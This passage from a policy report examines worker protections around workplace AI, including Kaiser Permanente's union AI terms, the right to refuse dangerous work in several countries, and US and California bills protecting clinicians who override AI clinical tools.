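The unions also wanted to protect workers who depart from an AI system's recommendation. Management answered that licensed clinicians already have the legal authority to make decisions and are accountable for them. Labour members pointed out that many of the people they represent have no licence but do have expertise that might justify a different decision. Management's answer is incomplete even for licensed staff. Melissa Beebe, the nurse at UC Davis, was licensed but still needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis flag.

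The word "override" became contentious and does not appear in the final text. Under that text, AI is to complement "clinical judgment and professional practice", and people are to check its output and be able to step in "as appropriate". Negotiators added "professional practice" to cover staff outside clinical jobs. The text does not specify who decides when intervention is appropriate, and it does not specifically protect a worker who intervenes and turns out to be wrong.

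These phrases come from the agreement's preamble, which also commits both sides to avoiding bias and upholding transparency. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble records shared values but sets no clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails. They suggest that local contracts may focus more on such protections.

The most definite promise in the AI terms requires Kaiser to inform the union, "per local practice", about any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. Disputes over this go through the procedures in local contracts. Kaiser would presumably have to tell an Alliance union about software that rated the tone of its members, but this clause would not let the union stop it.

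The *National Bargaining Update* from the Oregon Federation of Nurses and Health Professionals, an Alliance member, called the AI terms historic and said they would protect frontline workers. It also reported that managers in a separate group on staffing had refused that week even to commit to discussing patient scheduling with the unions, and had sought to bar grievances over it. Kaiser may have found AI easier to agree on because the AI terms left it with almost complete control over its decisions.

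### Two strikes and a change of contract

The two sides settled the AI terms on 22 August 2025 but could not agree on pay. Their contracts expired at the end of September, and Alliance unions held a five-day strike in October.

Kaiser then ended national bargaining. Kaiser Permanente's *Know the facts about the shift to local bargaining* (2026) dates the decision to 21 January, although Kochan and colleagues put it in February. Kaiser argued that local talks would get workers their raises sooner. UNAC/UHCP, an Alliance union with 31,000 members at Kaiser in California and Hawaii, saw the change as an attempt to divide the unions. Its members went on strike on 26 January and returned to work on 24 February, according to UNAC/UHCP's *Bargaining Updates* (2026).

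By 16 April, workers had ratified 52 local contracts covering more than 61,000 people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The general wage rise was 21.5%, the figure Kaiser had offered in October. The AI terms stayed in place throughout, and Kochan and colleagues credit both sides with keeping to them.

The terms' current legal force is less clear. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties added the terms to each local contract, but OFNHP (2026) told its members before their vote that the terms on worker voice in AI would go into a separate Partnership Addendum.

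The difference matters because American labour law distinguishes between mandatory subjects of bargaining, such as wages and working conditions, and permissive ones, which an employer may decline to negotiate. The settlement moved mandatory subjects into local contracts, where OFNHP expected workers to be able to file grievances over violations, and permissive subjects into the addendum. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026), a presentation to members, also lists partnership structures and unit-based teams in the addendum.

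The unions' version is more likely to be right about the task force and the teams, since union leaders were explaining to members where each provision would go. The monitoring promise may be an exception, because its wording refers disputes to the local contracts.

The addendum may also expire before the wage agreements. *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (Kaiser Permanente, 2026), which covers unions in Oregon and Hawaii, sets an initial term for the addendum that ends on 31 December 2026. Talks on rebuilding the whole partnership are due to finish by the same date unless both sides extend them. If the two sides cannot agree on a new term for the addendum, it lasts as long as the 2018 partnership agreement.

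So the AI terms should not simply lapse on New Year's Day, but their future depends on a much wider negotiation. In April, senior Kaiser executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told employees in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that Kaiser would now "modernize" the partnership, but did not say what this would mean for AI.

### Whether the task force has met

The agreement required the parties to establish the task force within 120 days of ratification. The deadline was 18 July 2026 if counted from UNAC/UHCP's announcement on 20 March, or 14 August if counted from Kaiser's announcement that all 52 contracts had passed.

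In their July report, Kochan and colleagues treat the launch as still to come and urge Kaiser to appoint the executives who choose technology, not only managers who handle labour relations. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, an article from 28 September, refers in the past tense to a task force that set company-wide strategy, but it summarises the July report and gives no date for a meeting.

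By early December there was no sign of a public report that the task force had met or found a hazard. It may have met in private, since the agreement does not require it to publish anything. Either way, the Kaiser agreement is evidence of what an employer and unions can negotiate, but it does not yet show whether a joint committee on AI detects hazards.

Other Kaiser workers have taken their concerns elsewhere. Nurses across California planned to picket on 1 September over short staffing and protections around AI in patient care (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) complained to California's health-plan regulator and the US Department of Labor about an automated system that assesses and refers mental health patients in Northern California. The union says no licensed clinician reviews the results.

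A joint committee on AI could usefully examine concerns like the NUHW complaint, which is about a possible hazard to patients. The committee could ask for the system's results and compare them with therapists' own assessments, though a regulator can investigate without the employer's agreement. The complaint came from a different union, so it does not show that the Alliance's task force failed.

### Comparing committees by their powers

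The Kaiser bodies look weaker beside older ones that were not designed for AI.

| Body | Information it receives | What it can recommend or negotiate | Can it delay or block a system? | Is finding hazards a stated task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser–Alliance task force | Planned and current technology, mainly in two or more markets | Recommendations, with no deadline for a reply in the AI terms | No | No, though members can raise concerns |
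| Kaiser unit-based teams | National and regional updates | Ideas for using technology and improving work | No power in the AI terms | No |
| Ontario joint safety committee | Known workplace hazards | Recommendations that the employer must answer within 21 days | Not by recommendation | Yes, for dangers to workers |
| German works council | Documents on AI tools, with a paid expert | Agreement on technology that can monitor staff | Yes, until it agrees or a conciliation board decides | Partly, through its say in accident prevention and health at work |

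None of these bodies has both the power to block a system and a clear duty to look for hazards to patients or customers. The German council comes closest to having a veto, but only over software that can monitor employees.

Ontario's committees have a clear duty to look for hazards but no veto. Where a duty and a veto conflict, the duty may be the better model for AI. A committee that had to approve every system would need to judge many products before anyone had used them, when its worker members know least. It would also delay good systems along with bad ones. A duty to look for problems, backed by a right to a written answer, makes more use of what workers learn on the job. If management refused to deal with a severe hazard, the committee would need to be able to turn to someone else, such as an inspector.

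Unions can also bargain for fixed rules instead of a committee. American screenwriters and actors won industry-wide terms on AI in 2023 after two long strikes, and the hospitality union UNITE HERE has agreements on technology with large hotel and casino companies. Kochan and colleagues regard the Kaiser deal as unusual because it provides for regular involvement throughout the contract, while giving less attention to guardrails. A fixed rule is easier to enforce, but its drafters have to know in advance what to forbid, and few would have thought to include a clause about sepsis alerts and dialysis catheters.

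Another example, which may suit hazard detection better, is the agreement between Pennsylvania and the Service Employees International Union to pilot AI among state employees and then evaluate it. During a pilot, reporting problems is part of the job, and the employer has a natural point at which to stop using the AI. How many problems evaluators find will depend on whether they count errors as well as hours saved.

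Kaiser and the Alliance could make their arrangement much more useful for safety without giving the task force a veto. The tracker could accept reports of faults as well as ideas, and the task force could review those reports at each meeting, starting with faults reported at more than one site. Kaiser could then reply in writing within 21 days, as Ontario's employers do. The two sides are due to renegotiate the partnership by the end of December, so they could add these changes to the addendum then.

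## The right to refuse dangerous work

Committees work slowly. Employers in Ontario have 21 days to answer a committee's recommendation, and the AI terms at Kaiser set no deadline. A worker beside a dangerous machine needs a quicker remedy. The right to refuse lets one person stop doing a task at once, without anyone's agreement, and in Ontario the employer must then investigate immediately.

### A refusal in Ontario

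Section 43 of the Government of Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990) lets workers refuse when they have "reason to believe" any of the following:

- A machine, device or other thing that they are to use or operate is likely to endanger them or another worker.
- The physical condition of the workplace is likely to endanger them.
- Workplace violence is likely to endanger them.
- The equipment or the workplace breaks safety law, and the breach is likely to endanger them or another worker.

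The section does not require the danger to be serious or imminent. A worker can refuse work over a colleague's safety only on the first and last grounds.

The Ontario Health Care Health and Safety Committee's *Guidance Note for Workplace Parties #7 Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* (2026), which union and employer representatives wrote together, gives the example of a hospital cleaner whose eyes start to burn within a few minutes of entering a small utility room with a strange smell. She calls her supervisor and says she is afraid to go back in.

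Under the guidance, workers should report a hazard before they refuse work. To refuse, they don't have to use the word "refuse" or mention the Act. The cleaner waits somewhere safe nearby. Her supervisor must investigate straight away with her and a worker representative, usually from the joint safety committee. If they solve the problem, she goes back to work.

In the example they do not. The supervisor and the representative both notice the smell, but only the representative's eyes sting. The supervisor guesses that someone has cleaned up a spill, thinks the hazard is minor and asks the cleaner to carry on.

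If the cleaner still refuses, a second stage begins. So far she has needed only a reason to believe that the room was dangerous, and according to the guidance she did not have to be correct. She now needs "reasonable grounds", which lawyers generally read as a stricter and more objective test. Her own symptoms and the representative's would help her meet it. Someone must notify the labour ministry, and an inspector investigates with both sides before deciding in writing whether the danger is likely. An inspector who finds a danger will typically order the employer to fix it. Otherwise the ministry expects her to return to work.

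The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* gives the ministry's view that a refusing worker is still at work during the first stage and should receive normal pay. The guide gives no such assurance about the second stage, when the employer can assign reasonable alternative work or, if there is none, give other directions. The rule is simpler in British Columbia, where workers are entitled to pay while the investigation lasts, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pandemic dangers properly managing work refusals in Canada today*.

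While waiting for the inspector, the employer may ask someone else to do the refused work. The employer must tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it, with a worker representative present, and that person has the same right to refuse. This rule is fair, and it also spreads information about the hazard. It works less well for AI, because the next person to use a faulty system may be in another city, and the rule only requires the employer to warn whoever is asked to take over the refused task.

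### The American rule

US law protects refusals in far fewer situations. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), concerned an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. A wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step on it. Several fell partly through, and on 28 June 1974 one fell to his death.

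Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, raised the danger with the maintenance superintendent and then with the plant's safety director. They asked the director how to contact the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and Deemer called the agency on 9 July. The next night their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's new order to keep off it. They refused, and the company sent them away without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and later put written reprimands in their files.

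The case turned on a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12. It begins by denying that workers have any general right to walk off the job over unsafe conditions, because they can normally ask the employer or OSHA to act. It then makes an exception for workers with no reasonable alternative. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* breaks this exception into conditions, all of which the worker must meet:

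1. The worker refuses in good faith, genuinely believing that there is an imminent danger.
2. The fear is reasonable, meaning that a sensible person in the same position would also see a real risk of being killed or seriously hurt.
3. The situation is too urgent to leave to the usual enforcement channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
4. Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, and the employer has not done so.

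The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. It reasoned that Congress had passed the safety law to prevent deaths, so it would be odd to read the law as forbidding workers to avoid a danger they reasonably thought might kill them. But the regulation does not require employers to pay workers for the time they refuse to work, and the Court left it to the lower court to decide whether docking the six hours' pay was discrimination. A worker who relies on the rule also risks dismissal if a court later finds that the refusal was unreasonable or in bad faith.

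Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act separately protects most American private-sector employees who strike together over safety, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and held that it did not matter whether walking out was reasonable. If a union has promised not to strike, section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act still allows employees to stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions".

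The law protects workers who stop work together over a hazard that isn't immediately life-threatening, but usually not a worker who stops alone. Even so, employers can generally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over working conditions, and the law does not protect a deliberate slowdown.

### Stopping work for other people

The international standard, Article 13 of the ILO's Convention No. 155, requires countries to protect workers from "undue consequences", in accordance with national conditions and practice, if they leave a work situation that they have "reasonable justification to believe" presents "an imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. Under Article 19, until the employer has taken any necessary remedial action, it cannot require workers to return to a situation where such a danger continues.

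These rights leave each worker to decide alone whether to refuse. Some countries also let a workers' representative stop work on their behalf, so that no individual worker has to confront a manager.

Ontario is cautious about letting members of a joint safety committee stop dangerous work. In most cases two members with certified training, one representing workers and one representing the employer, must agree before they can order the employer to stop work. They must find "dangerous circumstances", meaning that someone is breaking safety law, that the breach poses a danger or hazard to a worker, and that any delay in controlling it may seriously endanger a worker. If the two disagree, either can call an inspector. A single certified member can stop work only where the employer has voluntarily adopted that procedure or the province's labour board has imposed it on an employer that failed to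 protect its workers.

Health and safety representatives in Australia and Sweden can stop dangerous work without a manager's agreement. Under the model safety law that most Australian states and territories have adopted, a trained representative can direct colleagues in the same work group to stop if the representative has a reasonable concern that the work would expose them to a serious risk from "an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". The representative must first consult the business and try to resolve the matter, unless the risk is too serious and urgent to wait. Individual workers can refuse work on the same grounds.

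Sweden's Work Environment Act lets a safety representative stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health if the employer does not remedy the danger when asked. The stop lasts until the Swedish Work Environment Authority decides the matter, and the representative is not liable for the employer's losses.

| Power | Who can use it | Danger required | What stops |
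|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, refusal | Any worker, with limits for some jobs | Likely to endanger the worker or, on some grounds, a colleague | That worker's task |
| Ontario, stop-work order | Usually two certified committee members, one from each side | A breach of safety law that endangers a worker, where delay may be serious | The work or the equipment |
| United States, 29 CFR 1977.12 | An employee with no reasonable alternative | Real danger of death or serious injury, too urgent for normal enforcement | That employee's task |
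| ILO Convention 155, Article 13 | Any worker the convention covers | Imminent and serious danger to life or health | That worker's presence |
| Australia, model law | A trained safety representative | Serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard | The work group's task |
| Sweden | A safety representative | Immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health | The work, until the authority decides |

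The stronger powers suit AI systems better in that they can protect every worker exposed to a fault. If one warehouse worker refuses to go near a faulty robot, the robot keeps running among everyone else, while a Swedish representative could stop the work for all of them. The stronger powers also make false alarms more disruptive, since one person's mistake can idle a whole department. Ontario's requirement for two signatures should prevent some of those mistakes, but it also lets a manager who opposes a stoppage delay the decision until an inspector arrives.

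### A robot that moves unpredictably

Suppose a mobile robot in a warehouse has twice reversed towards a picker without warning. The right to refuse fits this case well, because the robot is heavy and could injure the picker at any moment.

Even so, the wording of Ontario's law matters. A picker who loads the robot probably "uses" it, and can refuse on the ground that it endangers the picker or a coworker. A picker whom the robots only pass in the aisle may have to rely on the physical condition of the workplace, which covers only danger to that picker. Neither picker has to explain why the robot moves as it does, which is an advantage with AI because the employer may not know either.

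An American picker would need to show a real danger of death or serious injury, which is plausible if the robot is heavy or fast enough. Deemer and Cornwell had a strong case because a colleague had died 12 days earlier. Records of near misses with the robot would similarly help the picker. But if the supervisor offered to keep robots out of the aisle until a technician came, the picker would have a reasonable alternative to refusing.

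An intermittent fault is harder to investigate than a missing guard, which is still missing when the inspector arrives. A robot that malfunctions once in 500 trips may run perfectly all afternoon, so an inspector who only watched it for an hour could easily send the picker back to a dangerous aisle. Ontario's inspectors have powers that could help. They can require the employer to operate a machine, produce records about it, and pay for a qualified expert to test it.

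### An unsafe pace

A warehouse picker whose target rises overnight from 100 items an hour to 120 is in a weaker position. Repeated lifting at that rate may well cause an injury, but probably over weeks or months, and nobody can say exactly when.

In Ontario, the picker could argue that the software is a "thing" that workers use and that it is likely to endanger them. The employer could reply that the scanner displaying the target is harmless and that the real dispute is about workload. The Act doesn't settle this. It doesn't require imminent danger, which helps the picker, but it was plainly written for physical equipment and premises. The ministry has also said that a refusal must concern the conditions a worker currently faces, so a forecast of injury next winter would be a poor basis for refusing.

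It is also unclear what the picker would refuse to do. The obvious response to an unsafe pace is to slow down, but the right in the Act is to refuse "to work or do particular work". An employer might treat someone who keeps picking at 100 items an hour as a poor performer rather than a worker exercising a legal right.

The US regulation would usually not protect the picker, because there is time to ask OSHA for an inspection before a gradual strain injury develops. It could protect workers where speed creates an immediate danger, for example when routing software sets a schedule that an exhausted driver can meet only by speeding. American pickers would generally do better to walk out together and rely on the labour law that protects strikes.

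Australia's test is more favourable to workers. Exposure to the hazard must be immediate or imminent, but the injury need not be, so a picker about to start a shift at a harmful pace has a reasonable argument if the risk is serious. Once the new duties in New South Wales take effect, they should help establish that a target can be a hazard, since the Act names excessive workloads and performance metrics among the risks a business must consider.

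### A clinical tool that endangers the patient

The right generally does not apply when an AI system endangers only a patient. Section 43 would not have covered Adam Hart's argument over the sepsis alert if it had happened in Ontario. Each of the section's grounds requires danger to the refusing worker or, in some cases, another worker, and the woman with failing kidneys was a patient. The US regulation would not have covered it either, because it protects employees who refuse to expose themselves to danger.

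Ontario's Act uses a broader phrase at the second stage, when the inspector decides whether the circumstances are likely to endanger the worker "or another person". But the nurse needs a valid ground for refusing before the case gets that far, so the phrase would probably not help.

During the pandemic, an Ontario teacher refused to work, partly because she thought her pupils lacked adequate masks. The Peterborough Examiner's *Some teachers refuse work due to concerns over virus* reports that inspectors decided most of her concerns about the pupils' protection were not relevant to her own safety as a worker. She was back in the classroom by that Friday. She argued that she could not be safe if her pupils were not, which makes sense for an infectious disease, but a nurse could not make that argument about a wrong dose of fluids, which would harm only the patient.

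Some laws do protect refusals on behalf of others. British Columbia's rule covers equipment that a worker has reasonable cause to believe would create "an undue hazard to the health and safety of any person", as quoted in Mondaq's *OHS Month Part 2 Unsafe Work Refusals Now Narrower For Federal Workers*. Norton Rose Fulbright adds that "any person" is not limited to workers, and that workers in British Columbia must refuse such work. Under that wording, a nurse there would have a much better argument than one in Ontario. It would still be unclear whether an on-screen alert counts as a tool or equipment, and whether a workplace inspector would be willing to rule on a medical treatment.

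American seamen have a similar protection. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that they can refuse duties they reasonably fear would seriously injure themselves, other seamen or the public. Legislators can evidently extend the right to cover work that endangers people other than workers.

There is a reasonable case against letting hospital workers refuse work because it endangers a patient. Nearly any clinical disagreement could then become a refusal, and a labour inspector would have to decide whether someone needed fluids. Inspectors lack that expertise, and the patient could not wait for their decision. A right to override the AI tool in that single case would be quicker and would let the nurse keep working.

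Whether a worker can refuse also depends on who could get hurt, not on the kind of software at fault. If an Ontario hospital's tool wrongly rated a violent patient as low-risk and a manager sent a nurse in alone, the nurse could refuse on the ground of workplace violence. The tool's mistake might be the same sort of prediction error as a bad sepsis score, which endangers the patient rather than the nurse.

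### Nurses, firefighters and police

Hospital staff face a further obstacle even when they are in danger themselves. Ontario limits the right to refuse for police officers, firefighters, prison staff and people who work in places such as hospitals, care homes and ambulance services. They cannot refuse if the danger is inherent in their work or a normal condition of it, or if refusing "would directly endanger the life, health or safety of another person".

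Ontario's health care committee illustrates the first limit with a laboratory technologist. The risk of infection is part of the job, so the technologist cannot refuse to handle a blood sample just because the patient has an infectious disease. But the technologist could refuse to test for a highly infectious virus without the usual precautions of proper protective clothing, training and engineering controls.

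The same reasoning should apply to AI. A nurse on a psychiatric ward accepts some risk of violence, but not necessarily the added risk from software that hides a patient's history of assaults. A firefighter accepts smoke and heat, but could argue that a driverless car rolling towards the crew is not a normal condition of the work. The second limit would still prevent the firefighter from refusing at most fires, because stopping could leave someone inside a burning building.

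That second limit depends heavily on timing. A hospital porter could probably refuse to use an erratic robotic lift before a shift begins, if there is another way to move patients, but not while a patient is suspended in the sling.

The limits on the right to refuse dangerous work depend on the workplace as well as the job. They apply to hospital laundry and kitchen staff, but nurses who visit patients at home generally keep the full right. Health professionals may also have separate duties to their regulators.

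A separate rule bars teachers from refusing work when a student's life, health or safety is in "imminent jeopardy", according to KPMG's *OLRB clarifies rules around refusing unsafe work* (2024). The case it discusses began in March 2018, when a student seriously injured an education support worker. Three teachers who had seen the attack refused to work near the student, and a ministry inspector found they had no basis for refusing.

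Ontario's joint stop-work power has similar limits. It doesn't apply in workplaces that employ police officers, firefighters or prison staff. In hospitals it applies unless stopping would directly endanger someone, so two certified members could in principle halt a dangerous delivery robot in a corridor.

### How often workers refuse

Workers rarely take a refusal as far as the government. The Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Industrial enforcement statistics* show 840 refusals in its industrial programme from 2012–13 to 2016–17, with between 114 and 213 a year. The ministry recorded 35,868 complaints over the same five years, about 43 for every refusal. The Government of Manitoba's *Workplace Enforcement Activity* (2025) records ten reported refusals and 4,640 inspections between 1 April 2024 and 19 January 2025.

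These figures exclude most of the refusals that work best, because nobody has to call the ministry when a supervisor agrees that a machine is dangerous and fixes it. They may also exclude some refusals by hospital staff and others with a limited right to refuse, which Ontario's ministry said in 2020 it would investigate as complaints. The published tables don't show what jobs the refusing workers held, how secure those jobs were or whether the workers had a union, so they can't show whether the people most exposed to danger are the ones who refuse.

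Inspectors seldom side with the worker. Ontario received 266 refusal notices between March and May 2020 and by June had upheld only one related to COVID-19, according to HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met, the issue will be treated as a complaint*. The pandemic was an unusual test, because much of the danger came from a virus that was circulating everywhere and the science was unsettled. Teachers' refusals in a later wave had similar results. CTV News' *Some Ontario teachers are refusing work over school COVID-19 concerns* reports 11 refusals in education in one January week. Of the five investigations the ministry described as closed, one ended in an internal solution, and in the other four inspectors found that the case did not meet the criteria or was unlikely to endanger the worker.

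In federally regulated workplaces in Canada, more than 80% of decisions on refusals found no danger, according to an official's testimony published on openparliament.ca. Inspectors see only the cases the two sides could not settle, so the figure is a poor guide to refusals in general. If all the remaining decisions found a danger, they would make up just under one in five. In the earlier illustrative figures for AI systems, a 16% chance of a hazard was enough to justify a prompt check.

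### Discipline and misuse

Workers disciplined for refusing work they considered unsafe have had trouble getting protection. *When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected* (Harcourt and Harcourt, 2000) examined 272 decisions in such cases by Canadian arbitrators and labour boards, and found that employees had to meet many rigid conditions to be protected. The paper concluded that the decisions seemed to rest on the ideas that safety is management's business and that efficient production depends on obedience.

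These decisions cover only disputes that reached a formal ruling, so they exclude every refusal that a manager accepted. They are also more than 25 years old. Still, they show how badly a refusal could end, and a worker deciding whether to refuse is likely to think about the worst case.

Employers have the opposite worry, that workers will invent dangers to gain an advantage in other disputes. Whirlpool argued that Congress had rejected an earlier proposal, which critics called "strike with pay", because employees might use such a right to intimidate or harass their employers. The Court thought Congress had mainly objected to paying workers who refused. Business groups had also feared that inspectors would abuse a proposed power to shut down plants, but the congressman who dropped that proposal said the fear was undocumented.

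The official who gave the federal figure of 80%, which an employer might reasonably cite, said explicitly that a finding of no danger did not make a refusal illegitimate. The cleaner with the burning eyes would have been right to stop even if she turned out to be in no danger. Measuring misuse would require a count of refusals that workers knew to be groundless, and neither the Ontario nor the Manitoba figures include such a count.

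Few refusals reach an inspector, so only a small number of those can be dishonest. Even if a quarter of the refusals in Ontario's industrial figures had been dishonest, that would be about 42 a year across the whole programme. Misuse could be more common in the first stage, since a worker might refuse briefly to make a point and then give way.

The law also has some deterrents against abuse of this right. An American worker who refuses in bad faith can lose their job. The Canada Labour Code, which applies to federally regulated workplaces, lets employers discipline workers who wilfully abuse the right, but only after all investigations and appeals have ended. That order is sensible because employers who could punish suspected abuse first would also discourage honest refusals.

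AI may make honest mistakes more common. A worker who dislikes a new robot may mistake a movement its designers intended for a dangerous one. Better information about the system would settle many such cases in the first stage.

### Whether refusals prevent injuries

There is little evidence that refusals reduce injuries. The counts show the number of refusals and sometimes how inspectors ruled, but not what would have happened if the worker had kept working. The experiment in Bangladesh tested safety committees, not refusals. A similar experiment on refusals would be difficult because a legislature normally gives the right to everyone at once, which leaves no control group.

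Injury statistics are unlikely to show an effect either. Ontario's industrial programme recorded an average of 168 refusals and 750 critical injuries a year. If, for illustration, one refusal in 20 prevented a critical injury, refusals would prevent about eight a year, or about 1% of the total. Recorded critical injuries ranged from 580 to 823 a year over the same period, so a difference of eight would not be noticeable.

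Researchers could learn more by following individual refusals and recording whether the employer changed anything as a result. They would need records from joint committees as well as the ministry, so that refusals that end in the first stage are included. For a refusal over an AI system, they should also check whether the change reached other workplaces using the same system, because the picker's refusal may fix the problem in one aisle while the same software runs unchanged in many others.

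## Overriding an AI system's output or stopping the system

Refusing a dangerous task leaves the AI system running, but workers can also act on the system itself by overriding a single output or halting the system entirely. If a sepsis alert is wrong for dialysis patients and flags 40 of them in a month across a hospital group, a nurse who overrides it protects one patient, and the other 39 depend on their own nurses noticing the error. Halting the alert protects all 40, but also removes it for the patients it works for.

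An override has to be quick, and a mistaken one usually hurts one person at most. Because stopping the system by mistake can hurt many people, it makes sense to have someone else check that decision soon afterwards.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

Workers in Toyota's assembly plants who see a defect can stop their section of the line by pulling a cord above it or, in some newer plants, pressing a button. Jeffrey Liker describes the sequence in *The Toyota Way* (2004). The pull turns on a light and calls a team leader, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, typically 15 to 30 seconds later. If the leader solves the problem in time, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise that section of the line stops automatically. A few cars wait between sections, so the rest of the plant can keep running for some minutes. The team then looks for the cause and may change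 how everyone does that step.

Workers can pull the cord without proving that the defect is serious, and the line stops unless somebody deals with the problem. Robodebt had the opposite default. After Colleen Taylor reported the fault, the scheme continued because nobody senior chose to stop it.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted Toyota's idea in 2002. Any employee can raise an alert about a danger to patients, and managers must respond and stop the process if necessary.

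A hospital could treat an override of a sepsis alert as a call for help, like the first pull of the cord on an assembly line. The nurse withholds the fluids and a senior clinician comes to look. If the clinician cannot explain the alert within an agreed time, the hospital suspends the automatic fluids order for patients with kidney failure, leaves it in place for others, and checks similar cases on other wards. A partial halt like this is much less disruptive than switching off the alert.

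The comparison with a factory has limits because a patient with sepsis, unlike a half-built car, cannot wait. A developer may also need weeks to find the cause of an AI fault, so staff need a safe way to work without the system in the meantime.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The bill covers employers, including health insurers, of health professionals who are licensed, registered or certified, or exempt from having to be. It applies to tools based on clinical guidelines as well as those trained on data, so it would include older point-based bedside scores.

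The first part requires employers to adopt a policy on using and overriding these tools. Professionals must be able to override an output promptly when they judge that doing so is right for the patient, even if that judgment turns out to be wrong. Employers must also tell staff which tools are present and train them in the tools' limitations and how to override them.

Each employer would need a committee that includes any union representing the professionals and has at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would meet at least quarterly, review how the policies are working and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review these suggestions, along with feedback from staff on outputs they often have to override. Unlike employers in Ontario, it would not have to answer in writing. Neither the committee nor an individual nurse could halt a system.

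The second part forbids employers to punish a professional for an override that follows the policy. Punishment includes a worse work schedule, a poor performance review or a lost promotion. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Professionals could also sue. A court could award up to three times their losses and another $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation of the ban on punishing overrides, and could order temporary reinstatement while the case continues. The Department of Health and Human Services would separately enforce the rules on policies and committees.

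The bill gives no protection against a malpractice or negligence claim over care that results from an override. A nurse who overrides a correct alert could still be held liable in court, even if she keeps her job.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US SB2997* recorded no further action by the end of August 2026. If the bill has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

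### AB 2575 and the governor's veto

California came closer to protecting overrides with AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation co-sponsored the bill. Ortega told Capitol Weekly that health workers face a "double bind" when AI is wrong, because they may get the blame if they follow it and risk retaliation if they override it (Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*).

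An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), would have required hospitals and clinics to disclose each tool's inputs, known risks and testing to the people who use it. The disclosure would have been due 90 days before a tool's first use. Hospitals and clinics would also have had to give staff an updated inventory every year, similar to one Kaiser's unions had requested and failed to get. The legislature dropped all these disclosure duties in late August.

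Even the smaller bill nearly failed. On 28 August only 18 of the 40 state senators voted for it, three short of a majority, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. The Senate agreed to reconsider and passed it on 31 August, and the Assembly accepted the changes that day by 51 votes to 16.

GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text, which had two main provisions. The first would have barred employers from retaliating against workers in direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding or relying on the output of an AI clinical tool. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required them to accept the tool's output or barred them from overriding it.

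That exception fits Adam Hart's case well, because under such a law a hospital could hardly have cited its sepsis protocol as grounds for discipline. The word "solely" weakens the law, because an employer with a second genuine reason for dismissing someone might escape liability.

The second provision was about lawsuits over harm to patients. A defendant can sometimes avoid liability by arguing that someone else's later act or failure was a "superseding cause", which breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from making that argument about a worker's failure to override the AI system. They could still have argued that the worker shared the fault, or that they had taken reasonable precautions.

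Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message that the retaliation provisions would have the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the provision on lawsuits in the message.

The final text was meant to address this objection. It required the commissioner to decide only why the employer had acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. Officials who handle retaliation claims often judge whether an employer's stated reason is the real one without being experts in the work. Still, if a hospital claimed to have dismissed a nurse for poor care and the only evidence was the override, the commissioner would have found it hard to avoid judging the care itself. The legislature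 could have asked the nursing board to advise on such cases.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, also sponsored by the nurses' association. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the law requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when an AI tool informs care. As Nonalgorithmic points out, neither AB 1979 nor the other health AI law that Newsom signed that day includes the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm. A hospital that disciplined nurses for every override would presumably struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps, but an individual nurse has no complaint procedure designed for such cases.

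*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had backed. Nicolle Pillion, who takes patients' calls at Kaiser, has a hoarse voice that made it hard to do well on software that scores empathy. She called the result a big win despite the vetoes.

### Whether overrides harm patients

Nurses argued that they are the last check before an error reaches a patient. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the California association's president, Sandy Reding, said that nurses catch such errors every day. Hospitals, physicians' groups and health insurers replied that nurses would also make some errors themselves. The California Hospital Association warned in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that workers could override tools "without review or supervision", and in *Urge Senators to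 Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that hospitals could not take corrective action after someone wrongly overrode an accurate alert.

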